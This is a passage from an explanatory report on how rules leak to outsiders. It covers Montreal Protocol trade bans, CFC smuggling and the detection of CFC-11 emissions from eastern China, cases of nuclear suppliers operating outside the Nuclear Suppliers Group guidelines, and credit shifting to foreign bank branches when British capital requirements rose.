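The Protocol exempted non-parties from its trade penalty if they proved that they complied with its controls. The penalty therefore depended on what a country produced and used, and a government that objected to joining for other reasons could still keep its trade by complying. The parties used the data a country submitted to decide whether it qualified. By 1997, no government had brought a formal trade dispute over the Protocol.

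Governments used a trade ban again for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires its parties to reduce HFCs and, from January 2033, to ban trade in them with countries that have not accepted the amendment. The amendment took effect in 2019, so outsiders have 14 years before the ban, compared with one year for imports of CFCs. India, which stayed out of the original Protocol until 1992, ratified the amendment in September 2021, according to Chronicle India.

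### Goods made with CFCs but not containing them

The most ambitious part of Article 4 concerned goods that were made using CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals or food flash-frozen with them. The Protocol gave governments five years from January 1989 to decide whether they could restrict imports of such goods from non-parties. McDonald expected the candidates to include televisions, video recorders and computers.

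In 1993 the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, an expert group that advises the parties, studied the idea and recommended against it. Laboratories could have detected traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at high cost. Electronics made using CFCs as a solvent would contain no traces to detect. The range of possible products was also enormous. The panel concluded that testing would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. The parties accepted this at their meeting in Bangkok that year, but asked the panel to revisit the question from time to time.

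The parties had the same problem with methyl bromide, a pesticide and fumigant. Farm products may pick up traces of it in a warehouse or a ship's hold, and an inspector would struggle to prove where the traces came from. The parties provided for a ban on trade in the chemical itself, including in cans and cylinders, but did not extend it to crops.

A border inspector can identify a refrigerator filled with CFCs, but enforcing a rule on how a factory cleaned its circuit boards would have required access to the factory or trustworthy records from it. Neither would have been easy to get in a country that had refused to join the agreement.

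### Why South Korea joined

South Korea is the best-documented case in which these trade measures seem to have changed a government's decision. It had good reasons to stay out of the agreement. Its CFC industry was growing and, according to the OECD study, it could probably have become self-sufficient, which would have made the export ban harmless. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were also much higher than the financial help it could expect.

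South Korea exported $13.5 billion in electronics in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were parties to the Montreal Protocol. Electronics factories used large amounts of CFC solvent for cleaning. In Japan, another major electronics producer, cleaning accounted for 47% of CFC shipments in 1986. Losing even part of these exports would have cost South Korea far more than its CFC plants were worth, and it joined the protocol in 1992.

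When South Korea decided to join in 1992, the parties were still considering whether they could ban electronics such as circuit boards. A year later they concluded that they couldn't. For most of its electronics exports, South Korea had therefore responded to a penalty that never came into force and would have been nearly impossible to apply. It could not have known this at the time. A ban on refrigerators and air conditioners was already certain, and the wording of Article 4 suggested that electronics might be next. If the panel had reported two years earlier, the case for joining would have been weaker.

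South Korea had other motives for joining too. Large multinational companies had made clear that they were abandoning CFCs, so an exporter that kept using them risked being left with outdated methods. Joining brought technical cooperation on substitutes. It also offered a possible grace period, but only if the country stayed below the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person a year. For South Korea's roughly 43 million people, the limit was about 13,000 tonnes, and consumption had been almost twice that. The threshold may help explain why consumption fell so steeply around the time the country joined. Stockpiling is another possibility, since the Protocol counts chemicals as consumed when a country makes or imports them rather than when somebody uses them.

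### The Multilateral Fund

India and China, which together had nearly 40% of the world's population, said they would join the ozone agreement only if rich countries provided adequate financial help.

At their London meeting in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. For example, if a refrigerator factory must replace equipment to stop using CFCs, the Fund can pay the extra expense but not the cost of running the factory. Developed countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and they may spend up to 20% of their share directly on projects in particular countries. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves projects, and if it votes, it needs a two-thirds majority in each group.

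The parties set the initial budget at $160 million for 1991–1993 and added $80 million to cover India and China. They agreed on another $510 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999, bringing the total to $1.29 billion over nine years.

According to project figures in the OECD study, the World Bank had $250 million of projects that would eliminate over 50,000 tonnes of annual use, or about $5,000 per tonne. The figure for projects run by the UN's development programme was about $7,800. At those rates, eliminating the 200,000 tonnes still in use in developing countries would cost between $1 billion and $1.6 billion, close to what the parties had promised. But spending was slow. By June 1997 the development programme had paid out only $62 million of its $158 million.

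China joined a year after the London meeting and India a year after that. Membership grew rapidly, and by 1997 only 24 countries were outside the agreement. Together they had about 120 million people, and none was a significant CFC producer.

The OECD study says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting. LegaCarta's list shows that some others had, including Brazil and Chile in March 1990. Brazil was a large user of CFCs, with about 11,000 tonnes in 1986, five times as much as India. It joined before the parties had agreed on the Fund, though it may well have expected one.

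### Why the bans and the Fund are hard to separate

The OECD study attributed the rarity of documented relocations to the various efforts to widen membership, but those efforts overlapped. The bans made non-parties a poor location for an export plant, and the Fund helped reduce the number of non-parties. Even if every company had explained its decision, those explanations would not have shown how much was due to each, because a country that joined for either reason was no longer a possible site.

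The study suggests that the Fund first brought in India and China, which left the remaining non-parties with so few trading partners that the bans made staying out unattractive. On this account, the payment strengthened the penalty, as in the joining game, where each new member makes staying out less attractive. The order of events is plausible, but the study doesn't show what would have happened with only one of the two measures.

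South Korea comes closest to a test of the bans, because it had large exports at risk and expected the Fund to cover only part of its costs. India and China come closest to a test of the Fund, because they said openly what they wanted. But both measures were present in each case. Regression studies try to separate their effects by comparing many countries.

Technology also helps explain why production did not relocate. In October 1986, before the signing, the American producer DuPont announced that it could have substitutes on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. The change went faster than the industry had expected. In 1989 DuPont predicted that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it raised the figure to 49%. Some of these methods saved money. Texas Instruments avoided more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs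 by redesigning its electronics production. A company has little reason to build a plant abroad for a product its customers are about to stop buying. In the leakage formula, cheap substitutes increase the demand elasticity, which reduces leakage whether or not anyone bans trade.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

Some of the clearest violations came from inside the agreement. Developed countries stopped almost all CFC production and imports at the end of 1995, but their drivers and shopkeepers still owned air conditioners and refrigerators that ran on CFCs. Alternatives cost more than CFCs, especially CFCs sold on the black market. *The Economist*, which the OECD study cites, reported in 1997 that for a time only cocaine was worth more than CFCs on the streets of Miami. Even so, illegal trade was an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, only about 3% of the roughly 720,000 tonnes a year that the United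 States, Europe and Japan had given up since 1986.

Besides passing off new CFCs as recycled ones, smugglers could hide them among other legal trade, because developing countries could still make CFCs and developed countries could still export limited amounts to them. Smugglers could also claim that a shipment was only passing through a country and then never send it on. Russia, which was still producing CFCs after its deadline, reported consuming 12,345 tonnes in 1996, 23,821 in 2000 and none in 2001.

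The bans on trade with non-parties were useless against this trade because the exporting and importing countries were usually both parties. In July 1996 Russia limited its exports to developing-country parties and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. In 1997 the parties agreed that each of them would license all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals from 2000, so that officials could compare countries' records. Any party still producing a chemical after its deadline would also have to stop exporting used and recycled supplies of it. The parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. Although they were willing to punish non-parties through trade, they preferred to help parties that broke the rules, and they recommended international funding for Russia, Latvia and Lithuania.

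### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

A larger violation began around 2012, two years after the deadline for developing countries to stop making CFCs. Air measurements revealed it, although it did not appear in paper records. China reported CFC consumption of between minus 214 and 102 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017.

Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, at a rate that scientists can estimate. This allows them to calculate emissions without asking any government:

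annual change in the amount of CFC-11 in the air = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

In round numbers, if the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and the average lifetime is 50 years, 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have added the other 50,000. Some emissions are normal because old foam and refrigerators still release CFC-11 made decades ago, but they should shrink every year as that stock runs down.

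In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could also slow the decline, and they estimated that these might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants.

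Finding the source required nearby monitoring stations. Instruments at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma take frequent samples, and readings jump when the wind brings polluted air. Researchers can use a weather model to trace where that air had been, then work out which pattern of emissions best fits thousands of readings. Using this method, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, calculated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

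The measurements could identify a region but not a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already looked for users of CFC-11 in China, and reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using it to make insulating foam.

China had been a party since 1991, so this was cheating by a member rather than leakage to an outsider. It ended fairly quickly once it became public. Montzka and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, found that world emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in one year, to near the 2008–2012 average. A companion study by Park and colleagues (2021) put 2019 emissions from eastern China at about 5,000 tonnes, below their level before the increase. The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement worked, though the air data cannot prove why factories stopped. The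 new foam will keep leaking CFC-11 for decades. The 2021 estimate was that illicit production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock of CFC-11 in products and equipment, so total production remains largely unknown.

Detection took a long time, even for a chemical that scientists had measured for decades. Emissions began to rise after 2012, but the first paper appeared in 2018, and scientists identified a location only in 2019. Rigby and colleagues could trace only 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China with confidence. Too few stations take frequent measurements near other industrial regions to show where the rest came from. If the illegal factories had been far from Gosan and Hateruma, scientists would have known that somebody was cheating but not which country the emissions came from.

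The network that gave the first warning is also vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2025 the US administration proposed a budget that would have ended funding for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration laboratories that run the Mauna Loa measurements.

Government reports are a poor substitute for air measurements because so much production is still legal. In a 2026 data report for the parties' 38th meeting, UNEP put reported production of phased-out substances at almost 596,000 tonnes in 2024. The Protocol's limits don't count chemicals that factories turn into other products, so production on this scale can be entirely lawful. An illicit flow as large as the extra emissions from eastern China would equal little more than 1% of reported production.

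## Nuclear exports: case histories of suppliers outside the guidelines

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines attach conditions to each sale, but the group has never tried to shrink nuclear trade as the Montreal Protocol shrank trade in CFCs. Leakage in this market therefore means a sale on terms that members have agreed not to offer. The evidence consists of individual deals rather than trade totals.

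### What members agreed to refuse

The 1978 guidelines were much weaker than today's. A buyer had to promise not to make explosives with its purchase, accept IAEA inspection of it, guard it properly and ask permission before passing on sensitive items. Members also promised restraint in selling enrichment plants, which can concentrate the uranium isotope used in bombs, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium, another bomb material, from used reactor fuel.

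A country could still buy an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one beside it. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to close that gap by requiring full-scope safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that France refused. French officials wanted common rules mainly to stop suppliers from undercutting one another. They also objected to treating buyers differently according to whether they had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

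The group could not settle this and held no meetings between 1978 and 1991. British officials had known since 1976 that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that no guideline covered. Stewart found that, without a forum, suppliers took several years to coordinate controls on even a few of these goods.

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought large quantities of equipment from Western companies for a secret weapons programme. Members responded in 1992 with the dual-use list and the full-scope safeguards condition. The condition had two exceptions, which McGoldrick, in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, considers significant loopholes. A "grandfather clause" exempted supplies that a member had already promised, and members could also export items essential to the safe operation of an existing safeguarded plant. In 2004 members added a catch-all rule for unlisted goods that might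 go to a weapons programme.

Members adopt guidelines by consensus, so any government can block a new rule or an exemption. But according to the IAEA circular, the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. Members that object to a sale can't stop it or expel the seller, even after the consultations required on dual-use goods.

### New suppliers in the 1980s

China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had entered the nuclear market by the mid-1970s, according to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019), which compiles a record of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014. Italy and West Germany joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in its first years. China stayed outside, as did Argentina, which sold research reactors to Peru and Algeria in the 1980s. In 1983 China agreed to build Algeria a larger reactor, a project that became public only in 1991.

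The guidelines allowed members to sell research reactors under safeguards, so an outsider's sale on similar terms was not leakage in the sense used here. China's reactor in Algeria was more worrying because Algeria accepted inspection of it only after the project became public.

Argentina's purchases show more about leakage than its sales do. Canada and the United States required full-scope safeguards from their customers, but most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not. McGoldrick describes how Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had joined the NPT, exploited this by giving lucrative contracts to the less demanding suppliers. Much of the business that the strictest members refused thus went to other members. Argentina began to change its own export policy before it joined the group in 1994. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* lists it among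 the states added to the 1978 guidelines before members revised them in 1992–1993.

### China's supply to Pakistan

France agreed in the 1970s to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but withdrew under American pressure. The 1992 condition later stopped members from selling Pakistan new reactors, because Pakistan would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. China was still outside the group, so the condition did not bind it. It supplied Pakistan with a 300-megawatt power reactor at Chashma, under safeguards, as part of a 1991 cooperation agreement.

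In the mid-1990s a Chinese company also sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, to the laboratory that ran Pakistan's uninspected enrichment programme. The United States considered sanctions but decided against them in May 1996, after China promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities.

When China joined the group in 2004, it declared the 1991 agreement, the first Chashma reactor and a second reactor, of 325 megawatts, that it had just agreed to supply. It claimed that the grandfather clause covered both reactors. McGoldrick thinks this claim was already dubious, because the 1991 agreement was a general framework and reportedly contained no commitment to supply reactors at Chashma. China later used the same argument for more reactors that it had not mentioned in 2004. He calls supplying those a clear violation, and the American government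 agreed. China went ahead, and four more of its reactors have since started up in Pakistan, two at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi.

China has completed more power reactors in Pakistan under contracts it signed as a member than under contracts it signed before joining. Its most important concession, the promise about uninspected facilities, came eight years before it joined and followed a threat of sanctions. On the public record, that threat changed China's conduct more than membership did, although membership may have discouraged worse sales that nobody knows about.

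### The Khan network

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan bought many of the parts it needed from European companies, because most members did not yet control dual-use exports. From the late 1980s Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, none of which could have bought it from a member. McGoldrick writes that since the 1970s no member has transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state that did not already have such plants.

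For Libya, the network divided the work among companies in several countries. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts, and a trading company in Dubai handled orders and shipping. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the group, and Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010. People and companies in Germany, South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey, all members by then, also took part. Khan benefited from poor enforcement within the group as well as from missing laws outside it.

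Pakistani officials blamed the sales on individuals acting alone. Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this, because the government had been interested in exporting centrifuges. Whether the government was involved affects the choice of remedy, because a trade penalty puts pressure on a government and helps only if that government controls the seller.

In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. A week later, President George W. Bush proposed that the group's members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without full-scale plants of its own. McGoldrick points out that members weren't making such sales anyway, and Khan's government wasn't a member. The proposal started years of argument inside the group about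 its members' commercial rights.

### Russia's sales to India

India's nuclear power station at Tarapur had four foreign fuel suppliers in turn. American companies built it, and the United States supplied its fuel until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of American exports, which India would not accept. France took over in the early 1980s, before it had adopted that condition. China, the only one of the four outside the guidelines at the time, supplied fuel in the mid-1990s, and Russia supplied it in 2001. Each supplier that withdrew gave up business without cutting India off for long.

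Russia had been a member throughout, first as part of the Soviet Union, but it exported reactors and fuel to India despite other members' objections. In the late 1990s it defended its reactor exports by citing a 1988 agreement, which predated the 1992 condition but, according to McGoldrick, did not commit it to supply anything. It defended the 2001 fuel shipment under the exception for safe operation, which the United States and other members called a violation. It signed another reactor deal in 2007 and delivered more fuel before members had agreed to exempt India from the condition.

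China and Russia justified their exports in nearly the same way, each describing an old framework agreement as a promise to deliver. An exception for existing contracts is hard to avoid when a rule changes, but in 1992 members did not require each other to list those contracts with quantities and dates.

### Did strict terms cost the United States its market?

The United States dominated the early reactor trade, and Russia is now the largest exporter. The United States was losing its dominance before the 1978 law made American terms stricter than those of most competitors. West Germany had already won its contract with Brazil, and Canada had sold reactors to Romania. The law may have contributed to the decline, but the whole market also shrank. In Gheorghe's record, nuclear transfers slowed after 1975 and there were only a few after 1990, so a handful of orders could change a country's share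 sharply.

Her case histories include several contests in which the buyer's reasons are known.

| Buyer and purchase | Winner | Main rival | What favoured the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, research reactor design, 1955 | Britain | France | A better design and more Indian control |
| India, first power stations, 1960s | United States | Soviet Union | Finance, technology and terms of use |
| South Korea, first power station, about 1970 | United States | Britain | Loans from the US Export-Import Bank and political pressure |
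| Romania, chambers for handling used fuel, 1978 | France | United States | A much lower price and lighter inspections |

South Korea's choice is evidence that the strictness of safeguards was not the main reason buyers chose one supplier over another. The British reactors ran on natural uranium, which would have made the country less dependent on American fuel and left more room for a weapons programme, but American finance and political pressure outweighed these advantages. In Romania's case, price and light inspections both favoured France, so the case does not show which mattered more. Argentina and Brazil are the strongest evidence that some buyers paid attention to safeguards.

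After 1992 every member set the same basic condition on exports. If that condition had been the main thing holding the United States back, it should have recovered some of its lead. Instead Russia gained ground, with heavy state support and, from 2010, an offer to build, own and operate plants in the buyer's country. Some American terms remained stricter, including a "gold standard" agreement under which the buyer gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Strict terms probably lost the United States some customers that wanted to keep a weapons option open, but finance and politics seem to explain more of the trade in ordinary power reactors.

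### Why members did not ban trade with outside suppliers

Under the ozone treaty, parties stopped buying CFCs from non-parties, but the nuclear guidelines restrict only what members sell. A ban on purchases would have been difficult to agree on, because France had rejected formal institutions from the start and several governments worried about looking like a cartel. A ban could also have cut into members' own fuel supplies, since some uranium producers were outside the group. According to Stewart, members considered inviting one of them, Australia, in 1975, but decided that they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too.

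A boycott by members would also have done nothing to stop the most dangerous sales, because Pakistan was selling centrifuges to other outsiders, not to members.

Members' conditions on their own exports did put pressure on outsiders. From 1992, members would sell almost no specially designed nuclear goods to a country with uninspected facilities, unless an exception applied. In 2005, a year after Khan's confession, members agreed to consider whether a buyer had effective export controls before supplying it. According to the IAEA circular, this is a criterion for specially designed nuclear goods and a factor to weigh for dual-use goods. An outsider that let its companies resell technology could therefore lose access to members' supplies. The 2005 change is the closest the group has come to a trade measure against outside suppliers, but it has little force against a country that members already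 refuse to supply.

The United States also acted alone. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1975, American officials threatened to withhold funding for reactors that American companies had already sold it and to end all nuclear trade with it. South Korea relied on American reactors and military protection, and it gave way. In 1979 the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme, but Pakistan already had the centrifuge designs and continued.

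Interdiction, the search or seizure of a shipment on its way to the buyer, became more organised in 2003, when the United States started the Proliferation Security Initiative. Participating governments agree to stop suspect cargoes within their own jurisdiction. The seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya showed that interdiction can achieve a lot with good intelligence. It is much less useful when a government ships the goods on its own aircraft.

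UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, addressed the gap that had helped Khan in Malaysia. It requires every state, whether or not it belongs to the suppliers' group, to establish and enforce export controls on goods that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Companies in countries outside the group must therefore comply with export controls too, but only once their governments have passed the necessary laws. Malaysia took six years to do so, and the resolution sets no automatic penalty for delay. Each government also still decides which exports to approve, so the resolution would not have prevented China from selling reactors to Pakistan.

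### The price of admitting suppliers

The group dealt with outside suppliers mainly by admitting them. According to Gheorghe, the United States succeeded in bringing in Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa but failed with India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan, all of which could have sold enrichment or reprocessing technology. Admission may have had less effect than the successes suggest, because three of the four countries had largely changed their nuclear policies before they joined. South Africa had dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1995, and Argentina and Brazil had already agreed to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

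India received much of the commercial benefit of complying without giving up its weapons. At the request of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards condition in 2008. The group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear goods for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, while India could keep other facilities uninspected. In exchange, India made several commitments, including to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and to follow the group's guidelines on its own exports.

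The exemption secured promises from a capable outside supplier but weakened the members' credibility. Countries in the NPT had accepted inspection of everything they had in order to trade, and McGoldrick argues that the exemption gave them good reason to complain. In the joining game, an outsider that gets the trade without accepting the obligation has less to lose by staying out. Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India, and China gave it part of what it wanted by selling it reactors without an exemption.

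Officials and experts who met in Brussels in 2011 could not agree whether the Indian decision was a one-off or a first step towards including every supplier. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that some of them thought stopping a small amount of Chinese trade was not worth the negotiation that an exemption for Pakistan would take. That view is understandable for a few inspected reactors, but it also gives the next member with a doubtful contract reason to expect that the group will not stop it.

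India's full membership has been in dispute ever since. India already follows the guidelines, so McGoldrick doubts that admitting it would strengthen controls. Admission would also give another government the power to block decisions. The argument for admission is that the group needs the cooperation of new exporters, and that countries without a say may see its rules as the work of a closed club. The United States and Russia support India's admission, while China has opposed it and favours Pakistan.

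India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. The group met in Seoul that June and agreed only to continue discussing the participation of states outside the NPT (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*). Both applications were still pending in 2024 (Hibbs, 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*). In May 2026, Ambassador Francisco Tropepi described the group's last three annual meetings to NPT members without mentioning either application (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). India was still seeking support that June, when Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to its bid (Tribune, 2026, *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

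### Does competition among suppliers spread the bomb?

Gheorghe's general explanation for these histories is that when many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other to get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. The buyer also has more ways to choose bidders. With ten suppliers available, it can form 210 different groups of four. Even when the buyer negotiates with only one supplier, that supplier knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

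Great powers want to stop this, and in her account the best way is a cartel, a group of suppliers that all apply the same rules. Whether they can maintain one depends on how many great powers there are and how intensely they compete. A single dominant power can impose rules on suppliers most easily. Two powers can manage it if their rivalry is mild, but several will struggle.

She tested this against 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons did so by 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals and suppliers competed freely. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had begun to cooperate on exports. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was dominant, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave them up.

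South Korea is her main example of the cartel at work. It wanted reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France, and American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. By January 1976 South Korea had begun to back down.

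This was two years before the group published any guidelines, and the decisive moves were private threats and compensation. The group did not meet for most of the period in which she credits a "highly effective" cartel. Stewart calls it an incomplete regime until the 1990s. She also writes that a transfer does not go ahead if one member opposes it, which is hard to reconcile with the national licensing described in the IAEA circular or with Russia's fuel shipment in 2001. Her evidence supports the power of the United States over particular suppliers better than it supports the power of the group's rules.

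According to the publisher's description of *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's later book, Iraq was one of the latecomers that ran into coordinated supplier discipline. Yet inspectors found in 1991 that Western companies had sold Iraq much of what its weapons programme needed. Gheorghe's 2019 article counts transfers of whole facilities and leaves out trade in parts. Supplier countries may have stopped selling complete plants while their companies kept selling components.

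Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, proposes two other explanations for the decline. One is that the NPT, regional agreements banning nuclear weapons and Resolution 1540 grew stronger over the same decades, regardless of the balance of power. The other is that suppliers may have learned from India's 1974 test how dangerous some of their exports were. Greater hostility among great powers would not by itself undo either of these changes. Gheorghe, by contrast, expects more proliferation as several great powers compete, and Early suggests waiting 10 to 20 years to see whether that happens.

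Other researchers question whether suppliers are mainly after sales. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010) argues that states share sensitive nuclear technology to improve their strategic position rather than because they need the money. *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann, 2012) treats even civilian nuclear exports as a tool of foreign policy. China's help to Pakistan, a rival of India, fits these accounts well. A supplier with strategic motives may keep selling even if members make the trade unprofitable, so a commercial penalty would have to be much larger to stop it.

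### Deals that leave no record

Members do not publish a list of the exports they refuse, so outsiders cannot check the IAEA circular's claim that almost all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. There is also no record of customers who never asked because they expected a refusal. If the controls deter many such customers, they are more effective than the known cases of evasion suggest.

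Secret sales can go uncounted for years. The public learned about China's reactor in Algeria eight years after the two countries agreed on it, and about most of Khan's exports only after 2003. The cases researchers know best are also unusual, because they were exposed. An intercepted ship exposed Libya's case, and a lost war exposed Iraq's. Nobody can calculate a leakage rate from these cases, because the numbers of refused sales and replacement sales are unknown.

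Archives help with older cases, but they open slowly. Stewart could reconstruct the group's revival in the early 1990s only after Britain released papers under its 20-year rule. On that timetable, the British files on the 2008 exemption for India will start to open in 2028 at the earliest.

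## Bank lending data: how much credit moved to lenders outside a rule

Bank lending is much better documented than nuclear trade, because banks report it to supervisors every quarter. In Britain, supervisors also recorded each bank's capital requirement and changed these requirements at different times for different banks. Researchers could therefore see how lenders outside a rule responded when supervisors tightened it for their competitors.

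### A capital requirement on a small balance sheet

A capital requirement sets a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets. Capital is the owners' part of the bank's funding, and risk-weighted assets are a total in which safer assets count for less. Suppose a bank has £10 million of capital and £100 million of loans, all of which count in full. If its supervisor raises the requirement from 10% to 11%, the bank can comply by lending less or by raising capital.

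| £ million | Before | If it lends less | If it raises capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Deposits and other debt | 90 | 80.9 | 89 |
| Capital | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Capital ratio | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Selling new shares is expensive because investors often see a share sale as a sign of trouble and pay less. A bank may therefore prefer to cut its lending, in this case by 9%. Most banks also hold some capital above the minimum and can let this surplus shrink instead.

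A foreign bank's legal form determines which country sets its capital requirement. Danisewicz, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015) explain in *On a tight leash* that a subsidiary is a separate company with its own board and capital, subject to the host country's rules. A branch is part of its parent and has no capital of its own, so the parent's home supervisor sets one requirement for the whole bank. The British requirements therefore did not cover branches of foreign banks.

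### The British experiment

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) is the source of the estimate that about a third of a lending cut leaked. It covers 104 regulated banks (48 British-owned and 56 foreign subsidiaries) and 173 foreign branches between 1998 and 2007. Most countries at the time applied the Basel minimum capital ratio of 8% to every bank, but Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set minimums for individual banks, which averaged 10.8% and went as high as 23%. The FSA reviewed many banks only every 18 to 36 months, and the data contain 132 changes to these minimums.

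A study like this can go wrong if supervisors raise requirements at banks that were about to lend less anyway. The FSA seems to have based its decisions mostly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting procedures, and later reviews criticised it for paying too little attention to financial risks. This makes the problem less likely here. Aiyar and colleagues also found that loan losses did not predict changes in a bank's requirement.

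The study measured loans to businesses outside the financial sector and excluded loans to households. It used employment growth in the 14 sectors to which each bank lent to account for changes in demand. When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over that quarter and the next three. Banks cut their assets and let the capital they held above the requirement shrink, rather than raising more capital.

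The researchers then tested whether the branches had filled the gap. Each branch needed its own comparison group, because a branch that lends to manufacturers gains little when other banks stop lending to hotels. The researchers therefore weighted regulated lending in each sector by that sector's share of the branch's loans. For example, if a branch had 60% of its loans in manufacturing and 40% in property, a 5% fall in regulated lending to manufacturers alone would count as a 3% fall for its group.

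Lending by branches and regulated banks might still move together, or in opposite directions, for reasons unrelated to the rule. The estimate therefore uses only the part of the change in regulated lending that could be predicted from changes in capital requirements. For each 1% that regulated lending fell for this reason, branch lending rose by 2.7% to 3.3%, or about 3% on average.

### The leakage in pounds

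A 3% rise in lending at the branches offset only part of a 1% fall at the regulated banks, because the branches were much smaller. The table shows the calculation for a 1% cut, using the study's averages.

| | Regulated banks | Foreign branches |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 104 | 173 |
| Average lending | £9.5 billion | £630 million |
| Change in lending | −1% | +3% |
| Change per bank or branch | −£95 million | +£18.9 million |
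| Total change | −£9.9 billion | +£3.3 billion |

Regulated banks cut lending by £9.9 billion and branches increase theirs by £3.3 billion, so total lending falls by £6.6 billion. Branches therefore replace about a third of the lost credit, a leakage rate the researchers calculate at 32.9%. A one-point rise in the requirement would produce a cut six to eight times as large, and if branches responded at the same rate, they would have to expand by 17–24%.

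Aiyar and colleagues think one-third is probably a lower bound, because it excludes loans made directly from abroad and money companies raise by selling bonds or shares. They expected branches to be the largest source of leakage, because a lender in the country knows more about local borrowers.

Regulated banks did not seem to take business from one another. In preliminary tests, the researchers found no significant response when a competitor's requirement changed. They attribute this to the branches' advantage over regulated banks. The branches' home-country requirements were typically 8%, while the regulated banks' requirements averaged about 11%.

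### Competition and transfers within banking groups

In *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) set out to measure how much of the leakage came from foreign groups moving loans from a subsidiary to its sister branch. They matched 21 branches with their sister subsidiaries and compared those branches with 96 that had none.

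A branch responded about twice as strongly to a higher requirement at its own sister company as to one at unrelated banks. The branch could take over a sister company's loan cheaply and keep a customer the group already knew. It may also have had weeks or months of warning, because the FSA did not publish the requirements.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if every regulated bank's requirement rose by one point. Regulated lending would fall by £60.6 billion.

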